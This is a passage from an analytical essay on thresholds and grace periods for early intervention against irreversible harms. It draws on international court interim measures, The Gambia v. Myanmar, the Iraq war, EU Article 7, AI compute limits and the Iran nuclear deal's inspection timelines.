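He acknowledges that such a system could help a despot suppress opposition, and that global governance could become a tyranny with no outside rival to bring it down. Building either is risky even if nobody intends to misuse it, so he treats the hypothesis as one reason for these measures and accepts that other reasons might outweigh it. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

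The economist Bryan Caplan had already developed the worry about tyranny in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that past totalitarian states faced foreign rivals whose prosperity showed their subjects that another life was possible, whereas a world government would have no rivals. Permanent tyranny is also an irreversible harm, so under Steel's consistency requirement, Bostrom's remedy must also be judged by its risk of causing the kind of outcome it is meant to prevent.

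Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposes an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, so that safety depends less on anyone having power over everyone else. This approach is attractive where defence is feasible, but it would give less protection against a mirror bacterium that can evade immune systems.

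Critics can also object that Bostrom's urn analogy gives no estimate of how many "black balls", or civilization-destroying technologies, remain to be discovered or when somebody will discover one. Watching everyone all the time is a severe intrusion to accept for protection against an unknown danger. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for a known technology that a small group could use to devastate the world. In that case, it supports inspections, reporting duties and control over a few essential materials, which would intrude on far fewer people.

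### How courts act before they decide

Several international courts that normally defer to states already have a way to act early. They issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that freeze a situation until the judges can decide the case. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, calls them provisional measures. Its judges grant them under five conditions:

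- The Court appears to have jurisdiction over the dispute.
- The rights that the applicant wants to protect are at least plausible.
- The measures have a link to those rights.
- Without the measures, the rights could suffer irreparable harm.
- The matter is urgent, meaning that there is a real and imminent risk of such harm before the final decision.

An applicant for provisional measures does not have to prove that it will win or that domestic institutions have failed, so the Court can act very quickly. On 2 March 1999, Germany applied to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The next day, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him within hours. In 2001, the Court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding, which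 had long been disputed.

The European Court of Human Rights ordinarily hears a complaint only after the applicant has exhausted the remedies available at home. Under Rule 39, it can order interim measures before then, in exceptional circumstances and where there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Since 2024 the rule has defined this as harm to a right that "would not be susceptible to reparation, restoration or adequate compensation". Most of these orders bar a state from deporting or extraditing someone to a country where he may be killed or tortured. Turkey extradited two men to Uzbekistan in 1999 despite such an order, and in *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005) the court held that a state that ignores an interim measure violates the European Convention on Human Rights.

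The same court has also required states to provide for this pause in their own law. Asebeha Gebremedhin, an Eritrean photojournalist, asked for asylum at a Paris airport in 2005. France refused him entry. He could ask an urgent-applications judge to intervene, but the request did not automatically stop his removal. The Strasbourg judges halted the removal under Rule 39, then held in *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) that a person who faces a real risk of torture must have access to a "suspensive" remedy, meaning one that automatically suspends removal. France changed its law later that year.

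*De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012) concerned a young Brazilian whom French officials deported from French Guiana, where he had lived since childhood, less than an hour after he asked a local court to stop them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because nobody had seriously examined his case. The Court requires automatic suspension of a removal when the person risks torture or death, but it did not extend that requirement to removals that threaten only family life. The deported man was later able to return to his family. The required strength of the domestic safeguard thus depends on how severe and permanent the harm would be.

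Suspensive remedies suit dangerous projects well because they protect people while leaving the decision with domestic institutions. In the earlier example, the regulator would close the laboratory 15 days too late because the laboratory had 75 days to contest the order. If the law stopped the work as soon as the regulator applied for closure on day 60, the regulator would act in time, the laboratory would still get its hearing, and no outside authority would have to intervene. But these remedies work only if somebody knows about the project and starts proceedings, and if the laboratory obeys.

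Sometimes the domestic institution itself needs protection. A Polish law that took effect in April 2018 lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which threatened to remove more than a third of them, including the court's president. The European Commission sued Poland on 2 October. On 19 October, before Poland had replied, the vice-president of the European Union's Court of Justice ordered it to suspend the law and restore the judges. The full bench confirmed the order in December.

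The Court of Justice in Luxembourg grants an interim order only if the case appears well founded, the matter is urgent because of serious and irreparable damage, and the balance of interests favours the order. It reasoned that Poland's Supreme Court decides cases finally, so if that court kept ruling after an unlawful purge, reinstating the judges later would not undo its judgments. Poland passed a law restoring the judges that November, and in June 2019 the Court of Justice held that the law removing them had breached the Union's treaties. The order succeeded because it came quickly, the government could comply by passing a law, and Poland had a strong interest in remaining a member in good standing.

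An outside authority that protects a domestic court from the country's own government is still interfering, but it also preserves an institution it could later defer to. Loss of self-government is therefore one of the harms that can justify acting early, even though acting early also takes away some self-government.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

Myanmar offers the best test of interim measures against mass killing. In August 2017, an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts in the western state of Rakhine. Myanmar's army responded with "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned their homes. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the eventual judgment, gives the judges' figures of at least 10,000 people killed, about 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed and more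 than 700,000 people driven into Bangladesh.

The United Nations human rights office had given warning in February 2017. After interviewing refugees from an earlier operation, it reported that the army had very likely committed crimes against humanity. No state took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice at that time, and the Court cannot start a case itself.

The Gambia applied to the Court on 11 November 2019, with the support of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its case relied on the 1948 Genocide Convention, which obliges its parties to prevent and punish genocide and lets them bring disputes about it to the Court. Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, went to The Hague to ask the judges to dismiss the case. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*, she argued in the *Financial Times* on the morning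 of the ruling that war crimes might have occurred but that refugees had exaggerated the abuses.

The judges issued their order on 23 January 2020, 73 days after the application and 29 months after the massacres began. They told Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya still in the country, ensure that its army and any irregular units committed none, preserve evidence, and report on its compliance after four months and then every six months. All 17 judges agreed, including the one Myanmar had chosen.

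In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), Myanmar told the International Court of Justice that it was already arranging for refugees to return, promoting reconciliation and holding soldiers to account. The judges said that these steps did not seem enough to remove the risk to the Rohingya, and that Myanmar had described no concrete measures to protect them as a group. The judges made this forecast about domestic institutions without accusing the government of bad faith or deciding whether anyone had intended genocide.

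Myanmar took some formal steps to comply with the order. In April 2020 its president instructed officials and soldiers not to commit genocidal acts or destroy evidence, and the government began filing its reports. *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* quotes a lawyer who called the reporting duty a new and "much-needed development", because states had often failed to comply with earlier orders. But the reports stayed confidential for years, so victims and outside experts could not check them. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that they became public only shortly before February 2026. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Court's amended rules now provide for publishing such reports unless a party objects and the judges decide otherwise.

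It is much harder to tell whether the order saved lives. The army did not repeat the 2017 campaign on the same scale in the next few years, but most of the Rohingya had already fled, and after seizing power in February 2021 the generals were fighting opponents across the country. In 2024 the army conscripted Rohingya men, while the Arakan Army, a rebel force drawn from Rakhine's Buddhist majority, captured most of the state. The order bound Myanmar but not the rebels. The United Nations refugee agency counted about 150,000 new Rohingya arrivals in Bangladesh in the eighteen months to July 2025. *Foreseeing Outcomes* (Liljeblad, 2026) points out that the state no longer controls much of the territory to which the refugees might return.

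The Court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2026, seven years after the application. By nine votes to six, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had made that finding against any state (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious human rights violations, but they were not convinced that it meant to destroy the Rohingya, because forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain what it did. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, criticise the majority for making genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

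In 2020 every judge was willing to order protection, because the order required only a plausible claim and an urgent risk. Almost seven years later, with far more evidence, the judges still disagreed about whether the crime was genocide. An authority that had to settle that question before protecting anyone would have waited until 2026.

The Gambia also asked for remedies because Myanmar had allegedly breached the first three measures of the 2020 order, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) deals with each measure separately. *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reports a breach of the duty to preserve evidence and prevent its destruction. The Mechanism, a United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, had supplied witness statements and analytical reports,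 and the judges gave them considerable weight. Evidence gathered abroad thus made up for some of what Myanmar had failed to preserve, but nothing could make up for a failure to protect lives.

On the duty to prevent genocide, the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined its soldiers' attacks. The duty also binds outside states. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Court held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, and must use whatever influence it has over the likely killers. But it added that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, writes that the Court now recognises that a breach may occur when there is a serious risk of genocide. That would let judges hold a state to its duty while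 people can still be saved.

The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate and, where warranted, prosecute the suspects, to let displaced Rohingya return safely, and to pay compensation. Myanmar has two years to report what it has done to restore the Rohingya's homes and property and what compensation it proposes. The judges cannot enforce any of this and can only report defiance to the Security Council. A week after the judgment, Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017 and now leads the country, said his government would not comply with the "inappropriate" parts of the ruling, according to AFP's *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026).

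## Setting the threshold for acting early

The rule must specify how much evidence is needed to act early, as well as which harms justify it. Any list of those harms should include mirror bacteria, but a rumour about them should not be enough to close a laboratory.

### Weighing the danger against the intervention

The simplest threshold compares the harm an intervention would prevent, on average, with what it would cost. Let p be the probability that a project will cause the harm unless the outside authority acts, L the loss that an intervention would prevent, and C the cost of intervening. The authority should act if

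pL > C,

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 100 units and intervention costs 10, the threshold is 10 per cent.

The probability p has to be the chance that the danger is real and that domestic institutions will fail to stop it. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a laboratory's organism is dangerous, and an even chance that the regulator would fail to stop a dangerous one in time, p is 20 per cent. An authority that used 40 per cent would be counting harm that the regulator would have prevented. Similarly, L should include only the loss that intervention would prevent. If a raid would arrive too late half the time, that is on average half the total loss.

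C is the hardest of the three to estimate. It includes the loss of medicines that a closed laboratory would have developed, the risk that somebody gets shot during the raid, and damage to self-government, which nobody knows how to express in the same units as deaths. The authority has a motive to underestimate that damage because other people bear it. A drafter can limit this by writing a minimum value for C into the rule, or by requiring the expected benefit to exceed the visible harms several times over.

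### The value of waiting

If there is a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 100, and intervening would prevent it at a certain loss of 10, then the average loss is 20 from doing nothing and 10 from acting now. The simple rule therefore favours acting. But the authority may also be able to wait until it knows more before deciding.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Economists call this the quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a government that can clear a forest for farming or keep it, but does not yet know how valuable the forest is. If the government waits, clearing the forest later is worth 140, while keeping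 it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Waiting lets the government pick the better option in either case, which it could not do if it had already cleared the forest.

Now suppose that a domestic inquiry into the suspected project would take a month and would give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the project is dangerous. The outside authority will act only if the inquiry finds danger. A dangerous project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing during the month. In 100 such cases, 20 projects would be dangerous and 80 harmless, with these results:

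- Two dangerous projects finish before the inquiry does, at a loss of 200.
- The inquiry identifies 16.2 of the other 18, and stopping them costs 162.
- It wrongly clears the remaining 1.8, at a loss of 180.
- It wrongly condemns 8 harmless projects, and intervening against them costs 80.

The total is 622, or about 6.2 per case, so waiting is better than acting now. If a dangerous project has a 50 per cent chance of finishing that month, the same calculation gives 12.7 per case, and acting now is better. The two options are equally good when the chance is one in three.

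The right decision changed even though the probability of danger stayed at 20 per cent, twice the simple rule's threshold. A high probability of danger therefore does not by itself justify acting today. The authority must also estimate how likely the project is to finish during the wait. But if the chance of finishing during the month is 10 per cent, acting now becomes the better option once the probability of danger passes about 34 per cent, largely because the inquiry mistakenly clears one in ten dangerous projects.

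Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* points out that irreversible pollution is a reason to regulate sooner, while regulatory spending that a government cannot recover is a reason to regulate later. Likewise, there is a reason to delay intervention if it would leave behind a permanent power to intervene. Suppose that this lasting damage raises the total harm from intervening from 10 to 15. Acting now is still better than doing nothing, but waiting is better than acting now unless the chance that a dangerous project finishes during the month exceeds about 59 per cent.

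Waiting is useful only if the authority will learn from it. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. That is plausible for a forest that botanists are already studying, but nobody learns about a secret laboratory just by waiting. An authority should therefore wait only for a particular inquiry that has a real chance of answering the question.

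A temporary freeze can be better than either waiting or acting. If the authority could halt the project for the month at a loss of 2, and the laboratory obeyed, the inquiry could finish however fast the project had been moving, and the average loss would be 6.6. That is slightly worse than waiting if the project is slow and far better if it is fast, so a freeze is attractive when nobody knows how close the project is to completion.

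### False alarms

An authority that watches many communities for a rare danger will raise mostly false alarms, even with a good test. Suppose one community in 1,000 is hiding a dangerous project, and the authority's test detects a real project 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless community only 2 per cent of the time. In every 1,000 communities, the test will flag about 20 harmless ones and, most likely, the one with the project. Any given alarm therefore has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being real.

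At that probability, an alarm does not justify an intervention that costs 10 to prevent a loss of 100, but it can justify an inspection that costs 0.5. If the inspectors always reach the right answer in time, inspecting first and intervening only when they confirm the danger costs about 1 per alarm on average, compared with 4.5 for ignoring the alarm and 10 for intervening at once.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If another test with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm is real would rise from 4.5 per cent to about 69 per cent. But if two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, their reports should count as only one test.

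Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of many tests of AI systems into a single scale of capability, then tested whether it could reveal a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data, their method usually detected an acceleration within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of the simulations without one. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

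### When the loss is almost infinite

As L grows, the threshold C/L falls towards zero. If C is still 10 and L is a million, the threshold is one in 100,000. If the loss is human extinction, and future generations count, almost any suspicion seems enough to justify intervening.

Governments have reasoned in roughly this way. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice-President Dick Cheney told American officials in 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, they should respond as if it were a certainty. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom shows where this reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an astronomically large reward. Pascal does not believe him, but hands over the wallet because the reward is so large that even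 a minute chance of it outweighs the loss.

One reply follows from Steel's consistency requirement, since the intervention may itself cause a catastrophe. Let r be the probability that it causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The rule becomes

(p − r)L > C.

The authority should act only if p is greater than r, however large the loss L is. As L grows, the threshold falls towards r, not to zero. The reply places little limit on milder measures, such as a polite request for an inspection, because r is close to zero for them.

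Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But small risks add up. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent. A cut-off like Buffon's should therefore apply to the combined risk from the whole class of projects, because every one of those laboratories would fall below it if assessed separately.

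People also cannot tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger by intuition. That uncertainty does not always favour restraint. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when scientists calculate a minute risk, the chance that their calculation is flawed may be much larger than the risk itself. A drafter can deal better with invented dangers by requiring specific evidence about the project in question, which the mugger does not have, such as an order for unusual materials or a witness who has seen the work.

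### Imminence and the last opportunity

International lawyers have argued about early action mainly in connection with war. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

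Webster's formula protects well against false alarms, because an attack that is about to begin is usually visible. It fails when the defender needs time to prepare. In the earlier example, foreign inspectors had to decide by day 90, a month before the laboratory would finish. The formula would not let them act that day because there was still time for deliberation, and if they waited until that time ran out, they could not arrive before the laboratory finished.

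In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test of imminence for self-defence against armed groups. Under his test, imminence depends on several factors, including the probability and scale of the attack and whether there are likely to be other opportunities to prevent it with less harm. Britain's attorney general adopted these factors in 2017. The right date for a decision about an irreversible harm is the last opportunity to prevent it, which comes at T − d, the point of no return less the time needed to act.

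For every suspected harm, there is a last date when an authority could still prevent it, however weak the evidence. The authority can use that date to decide when to stop waiting, but it also needs a standard for how sure it must be before it acts. Without one, a government that has nearly run out of time can treat its own deadline as proof of the danger.

The political scientist Michael Doyle offers a fuller set of standards in *Striking First* (2008). He asks how many people the threat would kill (lethality) and how probable it is (likelihood), which correspond roughly to L and p. He then asks whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated (legitimacy), and how far the threat and the proposed response each comply with the law (legality). The simple formula leaves out legality, but a state that has broken a treaty to hide its laboratory has a weaker claim to be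 left alone than one doing the same work lawfully and in the open.

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban objects to judging preventive wars one at a time, arguing that a permission for one state is also a permission for others in the same position. If a state may attack a rival that could become dangerous, India and Pakistan may each attack the other, and each has a reason to attack first. Wars would become more common, and leaders would start many of them by mistake. Luban still allows an exception against a rogue state whose conduct makes a future attack very likely. His objection is weaker when a single court or council holds the power, since rivals cannot then use it against each other at will. But it still gives drafters good reason to judge a threshold by everything it would permit, including cases they did not foresee.

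### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when a threshold is met on false evidence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American and British governments based their legal case on earlier Security Council resolutions that required Iraq to disarm, but they persuaded their publics largely by warning of the danger from these weapons. They invaded in March 2003. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

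If Iraq had possessed everything the agencies described, many people would have thought the evidence strong enough to justify drastic action. But some of the reports depended on the same bad sources. The main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. Analysts also took Iraq's past deception as a sign that it still had weapons, so a failure to find any looked like successful concealment, and an authority that reasons this way cannot discover that it is wrong.

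Waiting was also unusually valuable because United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were visiting suspected sites. On 7 March 2003, their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The American agencies thought Iraq probably could not build a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it obtained the nuclear material from abroad. By their estimate, Iraq therefore had little chance of finishing a bomb while the inspectors worked.

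Defenders of the invasion could answer that Iraq had let the inspectors in only because an army was gathering on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. This was a drawback of waiting, but the invading governments had created the deadline themselves, and it was not evidence of how close Iraq was to a weapon.

### "Serious risk" and "clear risk"

The International Court of Justice set a lower threshold in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre. It held that a "serious risk" of genocide is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it, but did not say how probable genocide must be for the risk to count as serious. Bosnia had to show only that Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of that risk, not that they knew the massacre would happen.

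A low threshold is easier to accept there because the duty covers only lawful means that a state reasonably has available. It can require a government to put pressure on its allies, but it does not authorise an invasion. The judges also separated the size of the risk from the quality of the proof. They wanted a high level of certainty that Serbia had breached its duty, even though the duty concerned a risk. Other outside authorities can copy this distinction. An authority with good evidence that a risk is about 20 per cent is in a much stronger position than one that is only guessing at that figure.

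The European Union separates risk from breach even more explicitly. Article 7 of its main treaty protects values such as democracy and the rule of law. The Council can declare a "clear risk of a serious breach" and make recommendations if four-fifths of the member states agree and the European Parliament consents. To declare that a serious and persistent breach already exists, every member state except the one concerned must agree, and that state can then lose voting rights. The original version, agreed in 1997, covered only existing breaches. The member states added the earlier stage in the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001.

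The earlier stage has still been slow. The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The Council held hearings on both countries but never voted on whether a clear risk existed in either. The Commission dropped the Polish case in May 2024, after voters replaced the government. By contrast, the Union's Court of Justice took 17 days to order Poland to suspend its purge of Supreme Court judges. A lower threshold evidently does little good if the people who must apply it can put off the decision for years.

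Hungary also changed government in 2026, when Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán. The Parliament could close the case in early 2027, according to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026). The centre-right EPP Group already wants to end it, and its *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that the country is no longer breaching the Union's core values. But Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that Socialist members are demanding further reforms, and that the case has become part of bargaining over a reshuffle of the Parliament. A rule for when an authority may intervene should therefore also specify what evidence would require it to withdraw.

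### Judgement or a bright line

"Serious risk" and "clear risk" both leave a great deal to judgement. The alternative is a bright line, a rule that depends on a fact people can check, such as whether a laboratory holds more than a stated amount of a pathogen. Governments then know in advance what they may do, and an authority has less room to invent an excuse. A bright line also saves the time that judges or ministers would spend arguing about how great the danger is. But the measurable fact is only a proxy for the danger, so the rule will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. People can also design a project to stay just below the line.

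A proposed limit on AI training shows both the appeal and the weakness of a bright line. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and exempt smaller ones from both. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

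The proposal sets a low training threshold because nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the harm from setting the threshold too high could be immense. It also calls for acting before training ends, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more invasive. In effect, the proposal places the point of no return close to the end of training.

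Such a line would raise many false alarms. Several widely used models had already crossed it when the proposal appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and nobody regards its release as a catastrophe. Scher and his colleagues accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI. Whether that loss is reasonable depends on how likely a training run just above the line is to be disastrous, and they say nobody knows that probability.

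Progress in algorithms creates a second problem, because it lets developers get the same capability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the number needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁴ operations at the start, if each rate continued and applied equally to small and large runs.

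| Yearly fall in operations needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Never |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

At the central estimate, a training run too small to need approval could, less than three years later, produce a model as capable as the best one allowed at the start. The pace may be slower for small runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Scher and his colleagues would also ban some research on algorithms and let the coalition change the thresholds, so their proposal does not depend on the original thresholds lasting.

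Higher thresholds have also become outdated. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A law that regulated only models above 10²⁶ would not have covered them. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported a Californian AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

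Regulators could try to base the threshold on something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but finds drawbacks, one of which appears in his own company's data. Three successive Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 because later stages of training had improved them. A limit on pretraining loss alone could push developers to put more effort into those later stages, which carry their own safety risks.

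Kaplan would instead test what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. This approach measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it reintroduces judgement. Outsiders can also check the results only if the developer gives them access, whereas they can estimate a count of operations from the number of chips and how long they ran.

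A fixed numerical threshold works better as a trigger for inspection than as proof of danger. If crossing it leads only to an inspection, the authority can set it low and tolerate many false alarms, then use judgement before doing anything more drastic. The threshold should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year for AI training, unless the authority has checked it against the latest models.

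## Setting the grace period

An outside authority whose evidence meets the threshold may still give domestic institutions a grace period to stop the project themselves. Legislators usually choose a round number, such as the month the Rome Statute gives states to reply to the prosecutor. But when the harm is irreversible, the speed of the project limits how long the period can safely be.

### The longest safe period

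Count the days from the start of the project, so that T is the day of the point of no return. As before, d is the time the outside authority needs to act effectively. Let a be the time it takes to detect the project, and v the time it takes to verify its suspicion and decide. If the authority gives notice once it has decided, and must still be able to act if domestic institutions fail, the grace period G can be no longer than the time that remains:

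G ≤ T − a − v − d.

Suppose detection takes 30 days, verification and decision take 14, and action takes 10, for a total of 54 days. If a project reaches its point of no return in 90 days, the authority can give domestic institutions at most 36 days of grace. If a project reaches that point in 45 days, the authority would be nine days late even with no grace period. For such projects, the authority must rely instead on prior approval, under which certain projects may not start until someone outside has cleared them, or on standing limits, such as a permanent cap on how much of a key material anyone may hold.

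A safe grace period can still be too short to be useful. The regulator in the earlier example needed 60 days just to arrange an inspection, so 36 days would not give it enough time to act unless the law let it move faster.

The authority can lengthen the grace period by giving notice as soon as it detects the project and verifying its suspicion in the meantime. Domestic institutions would then have 50 days to stop the 90-day project. But the authority would accuse more innocent laboratories and give guilty ones an earlier warning. Early notice would not help with the 45-day project, because the authority would have to act on day 35 and would not finish verifying until day 44.

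All these figures are estimates, and the start date is especially doubtful because outsiders may never learn when a secret project began. If detecting the 90-day project took 60 days instead of 30, only 6 days of grace would remain. An authority can avoid relying on the start date by estimating how much work remains when it finds the project. If its experts think the laboratory needs between 40 and 70 more days, the authority should plan on 40, subtract 24 for verification and action, and allow 16 days of grace.

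### The time limits in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Negotiators measured the danger by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Iran could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, whereas weapons typically need about 90 per cent. Under these standing limits, Iran would have needed longer to reach the point of no return, which left time for a grace period.

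The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces the nuclear deal with Iran, including its procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not resolve the concern, the agency could request access. The two then had 14 days to reach an arrangement. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had 3 more days to carry it out. The process could therefore take up to 24 days from the request for access, and the text set no deadline for the earlier exchange of explanations.

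Another procedure could restore sanctions on Iran. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, foreign ministers or an advisory board had 15 more, and the commission then had 5 days to consider the board's opinion. After that, the complaining state could notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure they could veto only that resolution, which would let the sanctions return.

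If Iran had contested every step, the two procedures would have taken 24 + 65 = 89 days. With a breakout time of 365 days, that left 276 days to detect the violation and make the response effective. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year figure was based on Iran using its declared plants. The 24-day procedure was for undeclared sites, which American officials had thought Iran was more likely to use. Sanctions also work slowly, because they cost a government money but do not directly stop its centrifuges. So d could easily be longer than the whole 276 days.

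Critics of the deal focused on the 24 days. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, contrasted the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that the framework agreement seemed to promise. Defenders replied that nobody can easily remove every trace of uranium from a building in that time. Later events partly supported both sides. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites even though Iran had been "sanitizing locations". Such traces can prove past work, but the agency could not determine whether the nuclear material from those sites was still outside its supervision, which an authority needs to know if it wants to prevent a bomb.

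A short deadline is of little use if a government can ignore it. The IAEA had an agreement that let it request access to sites in Iran at 24 hours' notice, but in 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two sites for about seven months.

### How the margin disappeared

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The 24-day procedure had originally taken up a small part of the breakout time. By that estimate, it was now more than three times as long as the breakout time. The deal had no mechanism for shortening its deadlines as breakout time fell.

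How much time remained depends on whether the point of no return is when Iran would have had enough enriched uranium for a bomb or when it would have had a working weapon. According to Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, American intelligence estimated before the June 2025 war that Iran would need nine months in total to build a weapon, which left time for a grace period. The argument for using the earlier point is that a government can hide a bomb's worth of uranium in a small space, and outsiders might never find it again. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would have detected an attempt to enrich the material further or divert it. But other governments would then have had only a few days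 to respond.

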